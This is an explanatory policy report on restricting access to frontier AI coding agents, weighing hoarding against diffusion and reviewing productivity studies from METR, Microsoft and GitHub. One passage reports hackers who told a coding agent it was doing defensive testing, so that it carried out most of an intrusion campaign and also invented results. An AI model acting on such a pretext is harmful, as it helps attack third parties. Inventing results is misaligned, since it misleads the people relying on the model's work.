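# Frontier AI Coding Tools as a Strategic Asset: Productivity Evidence, Restrictions on Access and International Safety

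## Why a government might keep coding models to itself

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given time. A handful of firms, nearly all American or Chinese, build them, and writing and testing software has become one of their main uses. In 2025 and 2026, governments began to argue over who may use these models. States have faced similar choices with satellite navigation, encryption and machine tools. A country that holds a useful technology can sell it widely to earn money and influence, or it can withhold it. Governments usually withhold technology through export controls, which require a government licence before it goes to foreigners.

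The product at issue is the coding agent, an AI system that plans, writes, runs and corrects software over many steps with little human input. A programmer asks in ordinary language for a change, such as a bug fix in a payroll program. The agent searches the program's files, drafts the change, runs the tests and uses any error messages to revise its work until the tests pass or it gives up. The programmer then checks the result. Nolan (2026), in *Top engineers at Anthropic, OpenAI say AI now writes 100% of their code*, reported that leading engineers at those two American AI companies had stopped writing code by hand.

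### Who can cut off access

Whether anyone can shut a user out depends on where the model runs. A trained model consists of its weights, a very large file of numbers, and anyone with the file can run the model independently. The leading American companies keep the weights of their best models on their own machines and sell remote access. The agent on the customer's computer sends the request and relevant files to the provider's data centre, where the model works out the next step and returns it. Chicago Policy Review's *America Is Creating Export-Grade Intelligence* (2026) contrasts this with the sale of a fighter aircraft, which changes little after delivery. A provider can monitor, alter, limit or withdraw a hosted model at any time, so a government with authority over the provider can make it cut users off.

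Restricting foreign access to a model can also cut off domestic users. When the US government moved against foreign access to two of Anthropic's models in June 2026, the company could not quickly sort its users by nationality, so it cut off everyone (Woodward and Rogoyski, *Sovereign by necessity*, 2026).

An open-weight model, whose weights anyone may download, has no such switch. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters (the individual numbers in the file). At one byte each, they take up about 2.8 terabytes, too much for a laptop but manageable for an organisation with a few servers full of AI chips. Once copies are circulating, neither Moonshot nor the Chinese government can recall them. Beijing could still stop Chinese firms from publishing the next generation, a risk that Woodward and Rogoyski think buyers of Chinese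 models underrate.

Capability also leaks from hosted models. A customer with remote access can collect a model's answers and train a weaker model on them, a practice known as distillation, and a spy can steal the weights. People who know the methods behind a model can also take that knowledge elsewhere. RAND, the American research institute, points out that a company can gather weights in one place and guard them, but know-how is far harder to contain because it is spread across code, documents, conversations and human expertise.

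### From code to national power

Coding gains could strengthen a country through its economy, through its hackers and armed forces, and through its AI research.

The economic reason is the easiest to quantify. In *Who is using AI to code*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues (2025) trained a classifier to recognise AI-written Python functions and ran it over 80 million contributions to projects on GitHub, the main public site for sharing code. By the end of 2024, AI wrote about 30% of the functions that American contributors submitted. When the researchers compared each programmer's output at different levels of AI use, they found that this 30% level was associated with 2.4% more contributions. Americans earn $400 billion to $600 billion a year for programming work, so a 2.4% gain would be worth $9.6 billion to $14.4 billion a year. Using the larger effects reported in randomised trials, the range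 is $64 billion to $96 billion.

Both ranges describe the tools of 2024, before agents took over whole tasks, and assume that open-source volunteers use AI much as company programmers do. They differ by a factor of more than six, entirely because of disagreement about uplift, the measured change in people's output when they use AI. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has since run trials on experienced programmers to measure uplift more precisely.

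The link from code to power is more direct in cyber operations, because breaking into a computer largely consists of writing and running software. In September 2025 Anthropic detected a hacking campaign against about thirty organisations and attributed it to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The hackers told Anthropic's coding agent that it was doing defensive testing, then had it do an estimated 80 to 90% of the tactical work, from finding weaknesses to sorting stolen data. A few of the intrusions succeeded, but the agent also invented results, so the hackers had to check its work by hand.

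Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reported in March 2026 that the best public models could complete more than half of a simulated attack on a company network, for only about £65 an attempt. Eighteen months earlier, the best public models had made almost no progress. Woodward and Rogoyski, who collect this evidence, also find gains for defenders. Google's Big Sleep agent found a flaw in the widely used database engine SQLite that only attackers had known about, in time for it to be fixed. A blanket ban on foreign users would keep such tools from a rival's hackers, but also from allies' defenders.

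The third route is through AI research, where gains can compound. Building a model takes a lot of programming to prepare data, write training code, run experiments and fix what breaks. A better coding model speeds up this work, so the next model arrives sooner and speeds it up further. Suppose two laboratories each need twelve months of work to build a new generation of model, but one has a coding tool that makes its staff work 1.2 times as fast, and each new generation multiplies that speed by 1.2 again. Its next three generations take 10, 8.3 and 6.9 months, about 25 in total, while the other laboratory's take 36. That is a lead of nearly eleven months, compared with six if the speed had stayed at 1.2 times.

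These numbers are invented, and real laboratories also have to wait for scarce chips to finish experiments, a delay that faster programming does not remove. How far AI companies have moved along this path by using their own coding models is a disputed empirical question. But compounding is why defence ministries care about a commercial lead of a few months.

### When hoarding pays

Hoarding means restricting others' use of a technology in order to keep an advantage over them. The holder gives up sales and goodwill and gets in return a rival's loss. The bargain pays when

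w × G × m > C

where G is the rival's monthly gain from the tool, m is the number of months until the rival has a substitute, w is the weight that the holder puts on a rival's loss compared with a gain of its own, and C is the holder's total cost in lost sales and goodwill. G × m is then the whole of what the rival forgoes.

If G = $2 billion, m = 4 and C = $6 billion, the rival forgoes $8 billion. A government that values each dollar of the rival's loss at half a dollar (w = 0.5) counts a benefit of $4 billion, which is less than its $6 billion cost, so hoarding is not worthwhile. A government that counts the loss in full (w = 1) has a benefit of $8 billion, so hoarding is worthwhile. Governments that agree on all the facts can therefore make different decisions because they weigh the rival's loss differently. The break-even weight is 6 ÷ 8, or 0.75.

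The figures are illustrative. For scale, the estimates of Daniotti and colleagues work out at $0.8 billion to $8 billion a month for the whole United States with 2024 tools.

For a country that cares only about its own income, w is zero, so the left side is zero. Between military rivals, w can exceed one. According to Chicago Policy Review, this is the main reason Washington changed course: broad sales abroad seemed to do the US little harm while it had no equal, but relative gains matter more against a peer. Towards an ally, w is negative, because the ally's loss also hurts the country itself.

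The length of m depends on the job. For a firm that wants a payroll program, Kimi K3 may already be a full substitute for the best closed models. For a military hacking unit it was not one in July 2026, when British and American government testers compared them. Woodward and Rogoyski report that across 41 recent vulnerabilities in V8, the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never reached the most severe outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, while the strongest closed models averaged twenty. On a simulated company network, Kimi K3 completed the whole attack once in ten attempts, and those models did so six or seven times. The testers had switched off the closed models' safeguards, so ordinary customers would have met more refusals. Woodward and Rogoyski call the gap real but narrowing, so hoarding would gain a government more time in hacking than in commerce,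 and less each year in both.

C is the term a government is most likely to underestimate. It grows with m, because every month of restriction means more lost sales. Losing goodwill can do more damage than losing sales. Woodward and Rogoyski compare frontier models with GPS, whose civilian signal the United States deliberately degraded until 2000. The possibility of being denied access helped drive Europe to build Galileo, Russia to revive GLONASS and China to build BeiDou, at a combined cost of tens of billions of dollars. Cutting off access can therefore shorten m as well as raise C, because it gives customers a reason to pay for a substitute they would otherwise have done without.

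Compounding, however, strengthens the case for withholding the tool. If the rival's loss starts at $2 billion a month and grows by a fifth each month, four months cost it $10.7 billion instead of $8 billion, and the break-even weight falls from 0.75 to 0.56. The loss also continues after the restriction ends, because a rival that finally obtains the tool has less research to build on. With strong enough compounding, withholding the tool is worthwhile at almost any plausible cost. Most of the disagreement over strategy is about whether such compounding occurs.

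### The argument for guarding a lead

In *The Free World Must Prevail*, a chapter of *Situational Awareness* (2024), former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner argues that a short lead in AI could give a country a decisive military advantage. He expects AI that automates AI research to lead quickly to superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly every intellectual task. Superintelligence would then compress decades of military research into a few years. In the 1991 Gulf War, a technological lead of twenty or thirty years let the American-led coalition destroy more than 3,000 Iraqi tanks while losing 31. Aschenbrenner expects a lead of one to three years in superintelligence to matter as much, and thinks a lead of months could be decisive if progress is fast enough.

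Aschenbrenner argues that a large lead makes safety easier. A country two years ahead of its rivals can use six months of that lead to make its systems trustworthy, but a country only two months ahead can't risk pausing. He doesn't expect a treaty to make a pause safe, because any party could gain a decisive edge by breaking it. He would wait until rivals can see that they will lose, then offer them non-interference and a share of the peaceful benefits in exchange for rules against the spread of the technology.

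Aschenbrenner's practical recommendations are narrower than a ban on foreign customers. *Lock Down the Labs*, another chapter of the series, deals with theft. An adversary that copies a model's weights has matched the whole investment in it, and Aschenbrenner estimates that algorithmic secrets are worth as much as having at least ten times the computing power. He recommends vetted staff, isolated data centres and government help, even if these slow the work, because he thinks the country is better off at 90% of full speed with its secrets kept than at full speed with everything stolen. Selling remote access to a coding agent does not directly give away weights or methods, but it does give the customer a tool that speeds up research. Aschenbrenner's premises could therefore support withholding such tools, although he argues mainly for better security.

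Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, share this concern but don't conclude that a government should keep coding models to itself. They would keep advanced chips, weights and the most dangerous capabilities from terrorists and rogue states. They oppose a bid for monopoly because a rival that saw it coming would have strong reason to sabotage it, and they think it implausible that secrecy could hold against a superpower. They also think wide adoption of AI will be decisive for national strength. So they expect m to be short against China whatever the laboratories do, and they aim their restrictions at actors who could do great harm with a tool even if they gained little from it economically.

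A more hostile reply, *Against Aschenbrenner*, objects that talk of a race for national survival helps to bring one about by justifying extraordinary measures that the other side then has to answer. In terms of the inequality, a government that announces a high w leads its rival to adopt one too. Guarding the lead still has advocates. Feith (2026), in *AI and the American Dream*, told a Senate committee in June that export controls matter for preserving America's technological, economic and security position against China.

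### The argument for diffusion

Jeffrey Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* that leadership depends more on spreading a new technology through the economy than on inventing it. The book, which Good Authority's *Who will win the AI race* (2025) summarises, draws on the economic history of Britain, the United States, Germany and Japan. Britain led in steam, for example, but the United States and Germany overtook it. In *National security and economic competitiveness implications of AI*, Ding (2023) compared China and the United States for the US Senate's intelligence committee. He sorted the indicators of a 2020 global innovation index into those that measure invention and those that measure diffusion, the spread of a technology to users, firms and countries beyond its maker. China's average rank for invention was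 13.8, close to America's 11.9, but its average rank for diffusion was 47.2, while America's was 26.9.

If that is right, G is smaller than it looks. A rival whose firms keep poor digital records and seldom use cloud computing will get little from even the best coding agent, so denying it the agent does it little harm. The count by Daniotti and colleagues is consistent with this. It found that AI wrote 11.7% of Chinese contributors' Python functions at the end of 2024, though the sample did not include Gitee, a domestic site that many Chinese programmers use. Ding recommends domestic measures: community colleges, applied technology centres and help for small firms. In a June 2026 interview with the Swiss bank UBS, he said that America has much more room for error than China in what he calls the "AI diffusion marathon", and that limits on foreign students and researchers worry him most. He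 also warned that a single bad accident could set back adoption for years, as accidents did for nuclear power.

China may not stay slow to adopt AI. Chan (2026), a Brookings Institution scholar, told a House committee that Chinese policymakers aim to use AI rather than to be the first to reach human-level general intelligence. Hao Chen, in Rajawali Foundation Institute for Asia's *Q&A with Hao Chen*, likewise describes a strategy that prioritises diffusion, and thinks American talk of an "AI race" obscures what the two countries are competing over. A rival organised around adoption would have a larger G than Ding's index suggests.

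Ding told the senators that his argument concerns economic growth and has less bearing on military power, which is where Aschenbrenner's argument begins. The two arguments also assume different timescales. Steam and electricity took decades to raise productivity because thousands of ordinary firms had to reorganise around them. A coding agent that speeds up AI research needs no such reorganisation, because only the few laboratories that built it have to adopt it. Ding's history is therefore a good guide to how coding tools affect the wider economy, but a poor guide to how their gains compound through AI research. A government's view of hoarding should depend on which of these effects it thinks produces most of the gain.

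Recent writers who favour diffusion put more weight on C. Rasser (2026), in *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down*, considers the spread of American AI at least as important to the country's position as leading at the frontier, and warns that each unpredictable shut-off pushes developers and governments towards cheaper Chinese models. Chicago Policy Review proposes a middle course of selling models below the frontier freely, keeping the strongest ones hosted so that access can be revoked, and telling allies in advance what could lose them access. This approach keeps the power to cut off access while trying to reduce its drawbacks.

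### Hoarding or restriction for danger

A government may also restrict a coding model because the model could do harm, regardless of who gains or loses from the restriction. From outside, this can look the same as hoarding, because a model that finds unknown software flaws is both dangerous and strategically useful. Three things can help distinguish the two motives: the government's stated reason, which users it exempts, and whether it treats equally capable models alike.

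A government's case for a restriction is credible when officials name a harm and offer evidence that others can check. "National security" is too broad a reason because it covers both preventing harm and seeking an advantage. Rasser proposes that no restriction should last without an independently validated finding and a written determination. Woodward and Rogoyski likewise criticize the June 2026 order for its lack of published criteria. Without such requirements, a government that wants an advantage can easily use a danger as a pretext.

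A government's motive for restricting a model is harder to disguise in the exemptions it grants. If the motive is safety, exemptions should go to whoever can use the model safely, so an allied power-grid operator with good security would get access and a careless domestic firm would not. Exemptions based on nationality alone suggest hoarding. That inference is uncertain, though, because export law applies only to foreigners, and a frightened government may use it simply because it is the law available. The rules the government adopts once it has had time to design something better are stronger evidence of its motive than the first order.

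If a capability is dangerous, it is dangerous in every model that has it. So if a government restricts one company's model while another's, just as capable, stays on sale, danger cannot be the whole explanation. Hoarding does not explain the difference either, since a state guarding a national advantage would hold back all its comparable models. Unequal treatment points to a third cause, such as haste, lobbying by a competitor or a quarrel with the company. This comparison works only among models that the government can reach. Washington's failure to act against downloaded copies of Kimi K3 is no evidence about its motives, because it cannot switch them off.

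## METR's trials of AI help for experienced programmers

How much a rival gains from a coding agent depends first on whether the agent makes programmers faster. METR has tested this in two randomised trials with experienced programmers working on their own projects. AI slowed the programmers down in the first trial, and though they seemed somewhat faster with it in the second, METR does not trust those figures.

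### The early-2025 trial

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the first trial, which ran from February to June 2025. Its sixteen participants regularly contributed to large open-source projects, whose code anyone may read and propose changes to. The projects averaged 1.1 million lines of code. On average, participants had worked on their project for five years and made 1,500 changes to it. METR paid participants $150 an hour.

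Each developer listed real jobs that the project needed, such as bug fixes and new features, averaging two hours each. They forecast how long each job would take with AI and without it, before a simulated coin flip decided whether they could use AI on it. When AI was allowed, they could use any tool they liked, or none. Most used Cursor, a code editor with a built-in assistant, running Anthropic's Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which were among the best models of the time. On the other jobs, they could use search engines but no generative AI. For every job, they reported the hours they had spent, including time spent on changes that the project's reviewers asked for.

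Fixing the jobs in advance matters because earlier field experiments had counted lines of code or finished changes. AI can raise those counts without more work getting done, for example by writing longer code. Becker and colleagues instead estimated the change in time for a given job:

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time without AI) − 1

Across 136 jobs with AI allowed and 110 without, the researchers estimated that allowing AI increased completion time by 19%, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The raw average time was 34% higher with AI allowed, but those jobs happened to be slightly harder, judging by the developers' own forecasts, and the researchers' regression corrects for this.

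Before starting, the developers forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they believed it had cut it by 20%. In fact, a job that would have taken an hour without AI took about 71 minutes with it, while the developers thought it had taken 48. Outside forecasters also expected AI to save time, with 34 economists predicting a cut of 39% and 54 machine-learning experts a cut of 38%.

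Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible causes of the slowdown, using interviews, subsets of the data and 143 hours of screen recordings. They found evidence for five, evidence against six and nothing conclusive on the other ten. Four of the five concern how well the tool suited the work. The developers knew their code so well that an assistant had little to add, and AI slowed them more on the kinds of task they knew best. The projects were large and complex, which the developers said made the AI perform worse. The AI also lacked the unwritten knowledge that long-standing contributors had. Its output was often unreliable. Developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions, and most reported making major changes to clean up its code.

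The fifth cause is over-optimism. Developers could choose not to use AI, so if they had judged its usefulness correctly, they should have been no slower with permission to use it than without. They lost time because they kept using a tool they wrongly believed was helping. In the recordings, they spent a smaller share of their time writing code and looking things up, and a larger share prompting the AI, waiting for it and checking its work. Some said working this way took less effort, which may be why they felt faster, though that is a guess.

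Sixteen people is a small sample, and the confidence interval doesn't account for how results might differ with other programmers and projects. *modelling variation in the metr uplift study*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong, estimates that repeat trials could produce anything from −55% to +193% if results varied between settings as much as they do in medical and economic trials. It puts the probability of a slowdown at 66% to 79%. Becker and colleagues warn against generalising, and say their results are consistent with large gains on small new projects or in unfamiliar code.

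### Why METR distrusts its second trial

METR began a second trial in August 2025, as coding agents such as Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex were spreading among open-source developers. METR (2026) collected data from 57 developers, ten of them from the first trial, on more than 800 tasks across 143 projects. METR kept the same method but changed the pay to $50 an hour.

| Group | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval | Equivalent speed |
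| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Early 2025, 16 developers | +19% | +2% to +39% | 0.84x |
| Late 2025, 10 returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% | 1.22x |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% | 1.04x |

Both of the later intervals include zero, so AI may have made no difference in either case. The new recruits' result is also odd given the first trial. They came from a wider range of projects, including smaller and less mature ones where AI should help more, yet their estimated gain was the smaller of the two. This could be chance, since the intervals overlap, or it could reflect which developers and tasks are missing from METR's sample.

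Randomly assigning jobs to be done with or without AI makes the two groups comparable, but it leaves out jobs that developers never submit. Between 30% and 50% of METR's developers said that they were holding back some jobs for fear of having to do them by hand. One avoided submitting work that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 by hand. Suppose a developer has ten jobs that would each take ten hours by hand, and AI cuts the time to two hours on four of them but makes no difference on the other six. With AI the ten jobs take 68 hours instead of 100, a saving of 32%. If the developer holds back two of the four jobs that AI speeds up, the measured saving falls to 20%, and if the developer holds back all four, it falls to zero.

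Developers who refuse to take part can also lower the average gain the trial measures. A growing share of developers told METR that they would not want to do half their work without AI, even when METR paid them to work on tasks of their own choosing. If those developers gain the most from AI, the trial is left with people who gain less.

Both arguments depend on the developers who expect the most from AI also gaining the most, and the first trial gives reason to doubt their expectations. But a developer can overrate AI on every job and still know which jobs it suits best. The arguments require only that this ranking be roughly right.

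The pay cut meant that developers gave up less money by refusing. Someone willing to work without AI for $150 an hour may not do it for $50. The cut also makes the two trials hard to compare, because the difference in their results reflects both better tools and a different kind of volunteer. METR thinks higher expectations of AI account for most of the refusals and lower pay for some.

Running agents in parallel also makes it unclear how long a job took. A developer might spend 10 minutes instructing an agent and checking its work, and do something unrelated during the 40 minutes it runs. The developer could record either 10 minutes or 50. Recording 50 would make AI look slower than it is, but METR says only that the reported times are unreliable for people who work this way.

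Some developers also abandoned tasks after learning that they had to do them without AI, and one finished none of the tasks assigned to be done that way. This damages the comparison more than holding tasks back does, because it happens after random assignment and so makes the two groups of tasks differ. If developers abandoned the tasks that were slowest without AI, the trial underestimated both the average time without AI and the time that AI saved.

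METR concludes that its estimates are probably a lower bound, and that developers were probably getting more from AI in early 2026 than a year earlier. It calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the increase.

### A survey and a fixed task

A survey avoids the refusals because nobody has to work without AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers, including software engineers, researchers and academics, how AI had affected their work. The median respondent reported working three times as fast. METR also asked in several ways how much more valuable their work had become, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times.

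The two answers differ because AI changes which jobs people take on. A researcher who uses AI to build an interactive dashboard in one hour instead of ten has worked ten times as fast on that job. But if the dashboard wasn't worth building by hand, the research has hardly advanced. METR's *Task Substitution and Uplift* separates uplift on the tasks people did before AI, uplift on the tasks they do now, and uplift in value. Uplift in value is the relevant measure for estimating national gains.

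The survey's figures are probably too high. Respondents put the value of their work in March 2025 at 1.3 times what it would have been without AI, yet at around the same time AI was slowing down the developers in METR's trial. The two groups are different, but the trial also showed how far people can misjudge their own speed. METR's own staff, who knew about that result, reported the smallest gains of any group. METR also examined seven respondents who claimed gains of ten times or more on at least two questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so enthusiasts may well be over-represented.

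METR's latest trial is still randomised, but everyone does the same task and can use AI. In *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), a pilot published on 30 November, participants had eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. (Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a model to a purpose.) METR randomly assigned them either Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5. The Fable 5 group took about 4.4 hours to match the Opus 4.6 group's eight-hour result, a speed-up of 1.8 times.

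People have much less reason to refuse to take part in the pilot because nobody has to work without AI, and they cannot withhold tasks because the job is fixed. However, the pilot measures the gain from using one model over another rather than from using AI over no AI. It also covers only one job, whose result a computer can score, and models do best at that kind of work.

### Why a time horizon is not an uplift figure

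METR's best-known measure doesn't involve people using AI at all. A time horizon is the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the researchers first estimate how long a human expert needs for each task, then fit a curve for each model that relates its chance of success to that time. In its usual form the curve is

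p = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(a − b ln t))

where t is the human time, p is the model's chance of success, and a and b are fitted numbers. The chance is one half when a = b ln t, so the horizon is e^(a/b).

The horizon was about an hour for the best models in March 2025. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) put it at up to 27 hours for public models in November 2026, on new and harder tasks with checkable answers. They found that horizons double about every 3.6 months, growing roughly tenfold a year.

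The trend in time horizons is more certain than any single estimate. In March 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gave Opus 4.6 a horizon of about 12 hours. The interval was wide, from 5.3 to 66 hours, because METR then had few very long tasks to test it on. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for errors in the human task times changed the doubling time by less than 10%, though the horizons themselves could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

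Even an exact horizon wouldn't give the uplift, because it leaves out the time people spend instructing the model and checking its work. Suppose a job takes a person T hours by hand. With AI the person spends c hours on instructions and checking, and does the whole job by hand if the model fails. Then

uplift = T ÷ (c + (1 − p) × T)

For a ten-hour job and a model with a ten-hour horizon, the model's chance of success, p, is one half. If instructing and checking take one hour, the uplift is 10 ÷ 6, or about 1.7. If they take five hours, it is exactly 1, and if they take longer, AI slows the person down. This happened in the first trial, where developers lost time even though they were using some of the best models available, whose horizons METR was already reporting as impressive.

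A programmer's job also includes work that can't be scored automatically. In November, METR had models design new tests of AI, and its staff judged none of them useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compared time horizons extrapolated from benchmark scores with those that OpenAI and Google reported from their internal work. At an 80% success rate, the extrapolated horizons were 33 times as long as OpenAI's and 41 times as long as Google's.

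### What a government could have inferred

In mid-2025, a government with only the first trial as evidence would have estimated G, a rival's monthly gain from the tool, at zero or below for expert programmers working on mature software. It would have had no grounds for applying that estimate to beginners or new projects, and field experiments in whole companies already suggested gains.

By early 2026 it could have said that G was probably positive, but not how large. If every programmer in a workforce with the wage bill that Daniotti and colleagues used, $400 billion to $600 billion a year, gained as much as METR's new recruits seemed to, G would be roughly $1.4 billion to $2.1 billion a month. With the returning developers' figure, it would be roughly $7.3 billion to $11 billion. The intervals around both estimates also include a loss, and METR thought the true gains were probably higher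 than its estimates.

The fixed-task pilot of November 2026 comes closer to what a government needs to know, because a rival that loses access to the newest model still has older ones. The US government acted against two models in June 2026, including Fable 5. A foreign laboratory limited to something like Opus 4.6 would have needed nearly twice as much working time on METR's task as one using Fable 5. But this was one task in one pilot, and a laboratory also does work that this kind of test leaves out.

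Time horizons are more useful to a government for estimating m, the number of months until the rival has a substitute. A rival whose best model has a quarter of the leader's horizon is two doublings behind, which is about seven months at the November rate. An error that inflated both horizons by the same factor would not change that estimate. To convert those seven months into a loss of money or research, the government would still need an uplift figure for the rival's own programmers, whom METR's trials did not sample.

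## Microsoft's rollout of coding agents and other field studies

METR timed individual programmers on one task at a time. Several companies have let researchers use their records to see what whole engineering departments finished after getting coding agents. That is closer to what a government would want to know about a national workforce.

### Microsoft, January to April 2026

In early 2026 Microsoft offered its engineers two coding agents that run from the command line, the text window in which programmers type instructions to a computer. All of its software engineers could use Copilot CLI, made by Microsoft's subsidiary GitHub, but only certain divisions and individuals had access to Anthropic's Claude Code. Engineers had already had an older Copilot inside their code editors for several years, so *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva,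 2026) measured what agents added to existing AI help, which is less than what AI adds to unaided work.

They counted merged pull requests, which are proposed changes to shared code that colleagues have checked and added to the main version.

Engineers chose for themselves whether to use the agents, so the researchers had to estimate what the users would have done without them. They studied engineers who had used either agent in the week of 5 to 11 January and had been merging code regularly before that. For comparison, they sampled engineers who never used either tool, split them into ten groups and averaged each group's daily output. They fitted a statistical model to the relationship between the users' output and those ten averages over the previous 461 days, then used it to project the users' output for the 115 days after the rollout. The users merged 24% more pull requests than projected,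 with an interval from 14.5% to 33.7%.

This method removes the effects of anything that affects everyone, such as holidays or a company-wide push, but not of events that affect only the early users, such as a product deadline in January. As a check, the researchers reran the analysis as though the rollout had happened in October 2025. They found a change of −1.1%, with an interval from −10.6% to +8.6%, so there was no clear sign that the early users were already improving faster than the others in the autumn. The early users may still have been the people with most to gain, in which case the figure is too high for the average engineer.

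The gain was 29% in February and 20% in March and April, a drop small enough that it could be noise. Earlier research on Cursor in open-source projects found a gain that faded within three months.

A second analysis compared different weeks for the same engineer. Engineers merged 15% more in weeks when they used an agent on three days than in weeks when they didn't use one, and 50% more in weeks when they used one on five or more days. Murphy-Hill and colleagues don't treat this as cause and effect, because people may use agents most in weeks when their tasks are lighter. Among engineers who used only one of the tools, Copilot CLI was associated with a gain of 25% and Claude Code with a gain of 11%. The researchers suggest that engineers may have used the two for different kinds of work, or that Copilot CLI fits Microsoft's own systems better. All three researchers work for Microsoft, which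 sells Copilot, and they disclose this as a possible influence.

The researchers also concede that counting pull requests rewards small, frequent changes and can miss costs such as more tangled code. Their study covers one company for sixteen weeks, and they call the effect on software quality the pressing open question.

### Older experiments and a company that tried to double output

The Microsoft figure looks similar to an earlier result. Cui, Demirer and colleagues ran three randomised field experiments with 4,867 developers and found that those given the original GitHub Copilot, which suggested code as they typed, completed 26% more tasks. Michels, Abu Ghazaleh and colleagues (2026), in *Vibe Coding*, compare that result with METR's 19% slowdown and conjecture that AI speeds up work on new code but helps little, or does harm, on mature code. They add that nobody has designed a study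 to test this.

In June 2025 the chief technology officer of a mid-sized business-software firm asked engineers to use AI to double their merged pull requests within twelve months. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at the firm from January 2024 to April 2026. It compared each developer with their own earlier output, and used colleagues whose AI use did not change in the same months to remove the general trend. The paper treats the results as an upper bound on what to expect elsewhere, because the firm did not cap what each person could spend on the tools.

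The announcement changed little. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI, then kept rising with use to about 1.5 times its earlier level. The firm's total output did not come close to doubling until the tenth month. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the rise, and the added pull requests were larger than before, so developers were not just splitting the same work into smaller pieces. The gains were concentrated in projects created since 2022 and barely visible in older ones, which is consistent with Michels and colleagues' conjecture.

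### Why ten times faster coding is not ten times more software

Writing code is less than half of a programmer's job. The blog post *93% of developers use AI coding tools. Productivity hasn't moved* cites an estimate by the consultancy Bain that writing and testing code take 25 to 35% of the work. The rest goes to understanding what customers need, reviewing, debugging, documentation and meetings. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) cites an older study of programmers working in their code editors, which found that they spent 70% of their time reading, navigating and reviewing code.

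If a share s of the job becomes k times faster and nothing else changes, then

speed-up of the whole job = 1 ÷ ((1 − s) + s ÷ k)

If writing takes 30 hours of a 100-hour project, an agent that writes ten times faster cuts the total to 73 hours, making the project 1.37 times faster (100 ÷ 73). Even if the agent wrote instantly, the project would still take 70 hours, so faster writing alone can make it at most 1.43 times faster. With Bain's range in place of 30%, that limit is between 1.33 and 1.54.

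For a government considering withholding the newest model, the gain over a rival's existing tools matters more than the total possible speedup. If those tools already write code ten times faster than the rival's people do, even instant coding would raise the overall speedup only from 1.37 to 1.43. The newest model is therefore worth withholding only if it also speeds up the 70% of the work that isn't writing code.

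Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, looked for this effect among more than 100,000 developers on GitHub. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active a year earlier, because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. The table shows the change 21 to 30 weeks after adoption for the 2022 autocomplete tool and for the 2025 agents, which developers supervise while the agents work.

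| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Lines of code | +228% | +741% |
| Files changed | +51% | +187% |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases (packaged versions) | +10% | +20% |

Wordy AI code inflates the figure in the first row. The gains in the top rows may also partly reflect some people picking up a new tool because they were about to be busy. Adopters of Docker, a programming tool with no AI in it, still made 23% more commits months later. Neither problem explains why the gain shrinks so steadily as work moves toward a release.

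Demirer and colleagues explain the pattern with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage below with human work, and neither can easily replace the other. With the values that best fit the autocomplete data, multiplying one stage's output by A multiplies the next stage's by

(0.75 × A^−3 + 0.25)^(−1/3)

Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. From that increase, the formula predicts 1.54 times as many files, and the measured figure was 1.51. The formula also predicts that an unlimited supply of code would raise the number of files by only 59%, and each later stage by less. The researchers call the model highly stylised and its values suggestive.

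They then looked at whether people were using the extra software. The number of new iPhone apps rose from 30,000 to 50,000 a month before the agents arrived to about 100,000 in April 2026, but the total use of each month's new apps in their first three months did not increase. The share with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. The new apps may be poor, or people may have no more attention to give them, and these data cannot show which. App stores also leave out the software that companies write for their own use, which accounts for much professional programming.

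### Review, bugs and incidents

At the firm that set out to double its output, He and colleagues found that each reviewer handled about twice as many pull requests. Within months, software was reviewing more of them than people were, and a growing share of the human reviews were approvals without a comment. As of April 2026, developers at the firm did not have to undo or repair merged changes more often than before, so the lighter checking had caused no measured harm there.

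Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, found worse results across 22,000 developers. Its report, *The Acceleration Whiplash* (2026), compared each team's two quarters of lowest AI use with its two quarters of highest use. Tasks completed per developer rose by 34%, but the median time a change spent in review rose by 441%, bugs per developer by 54%, and incidents (failures in live systems) per pull request by 243%. Teams also merged 31% more pull requests without review.

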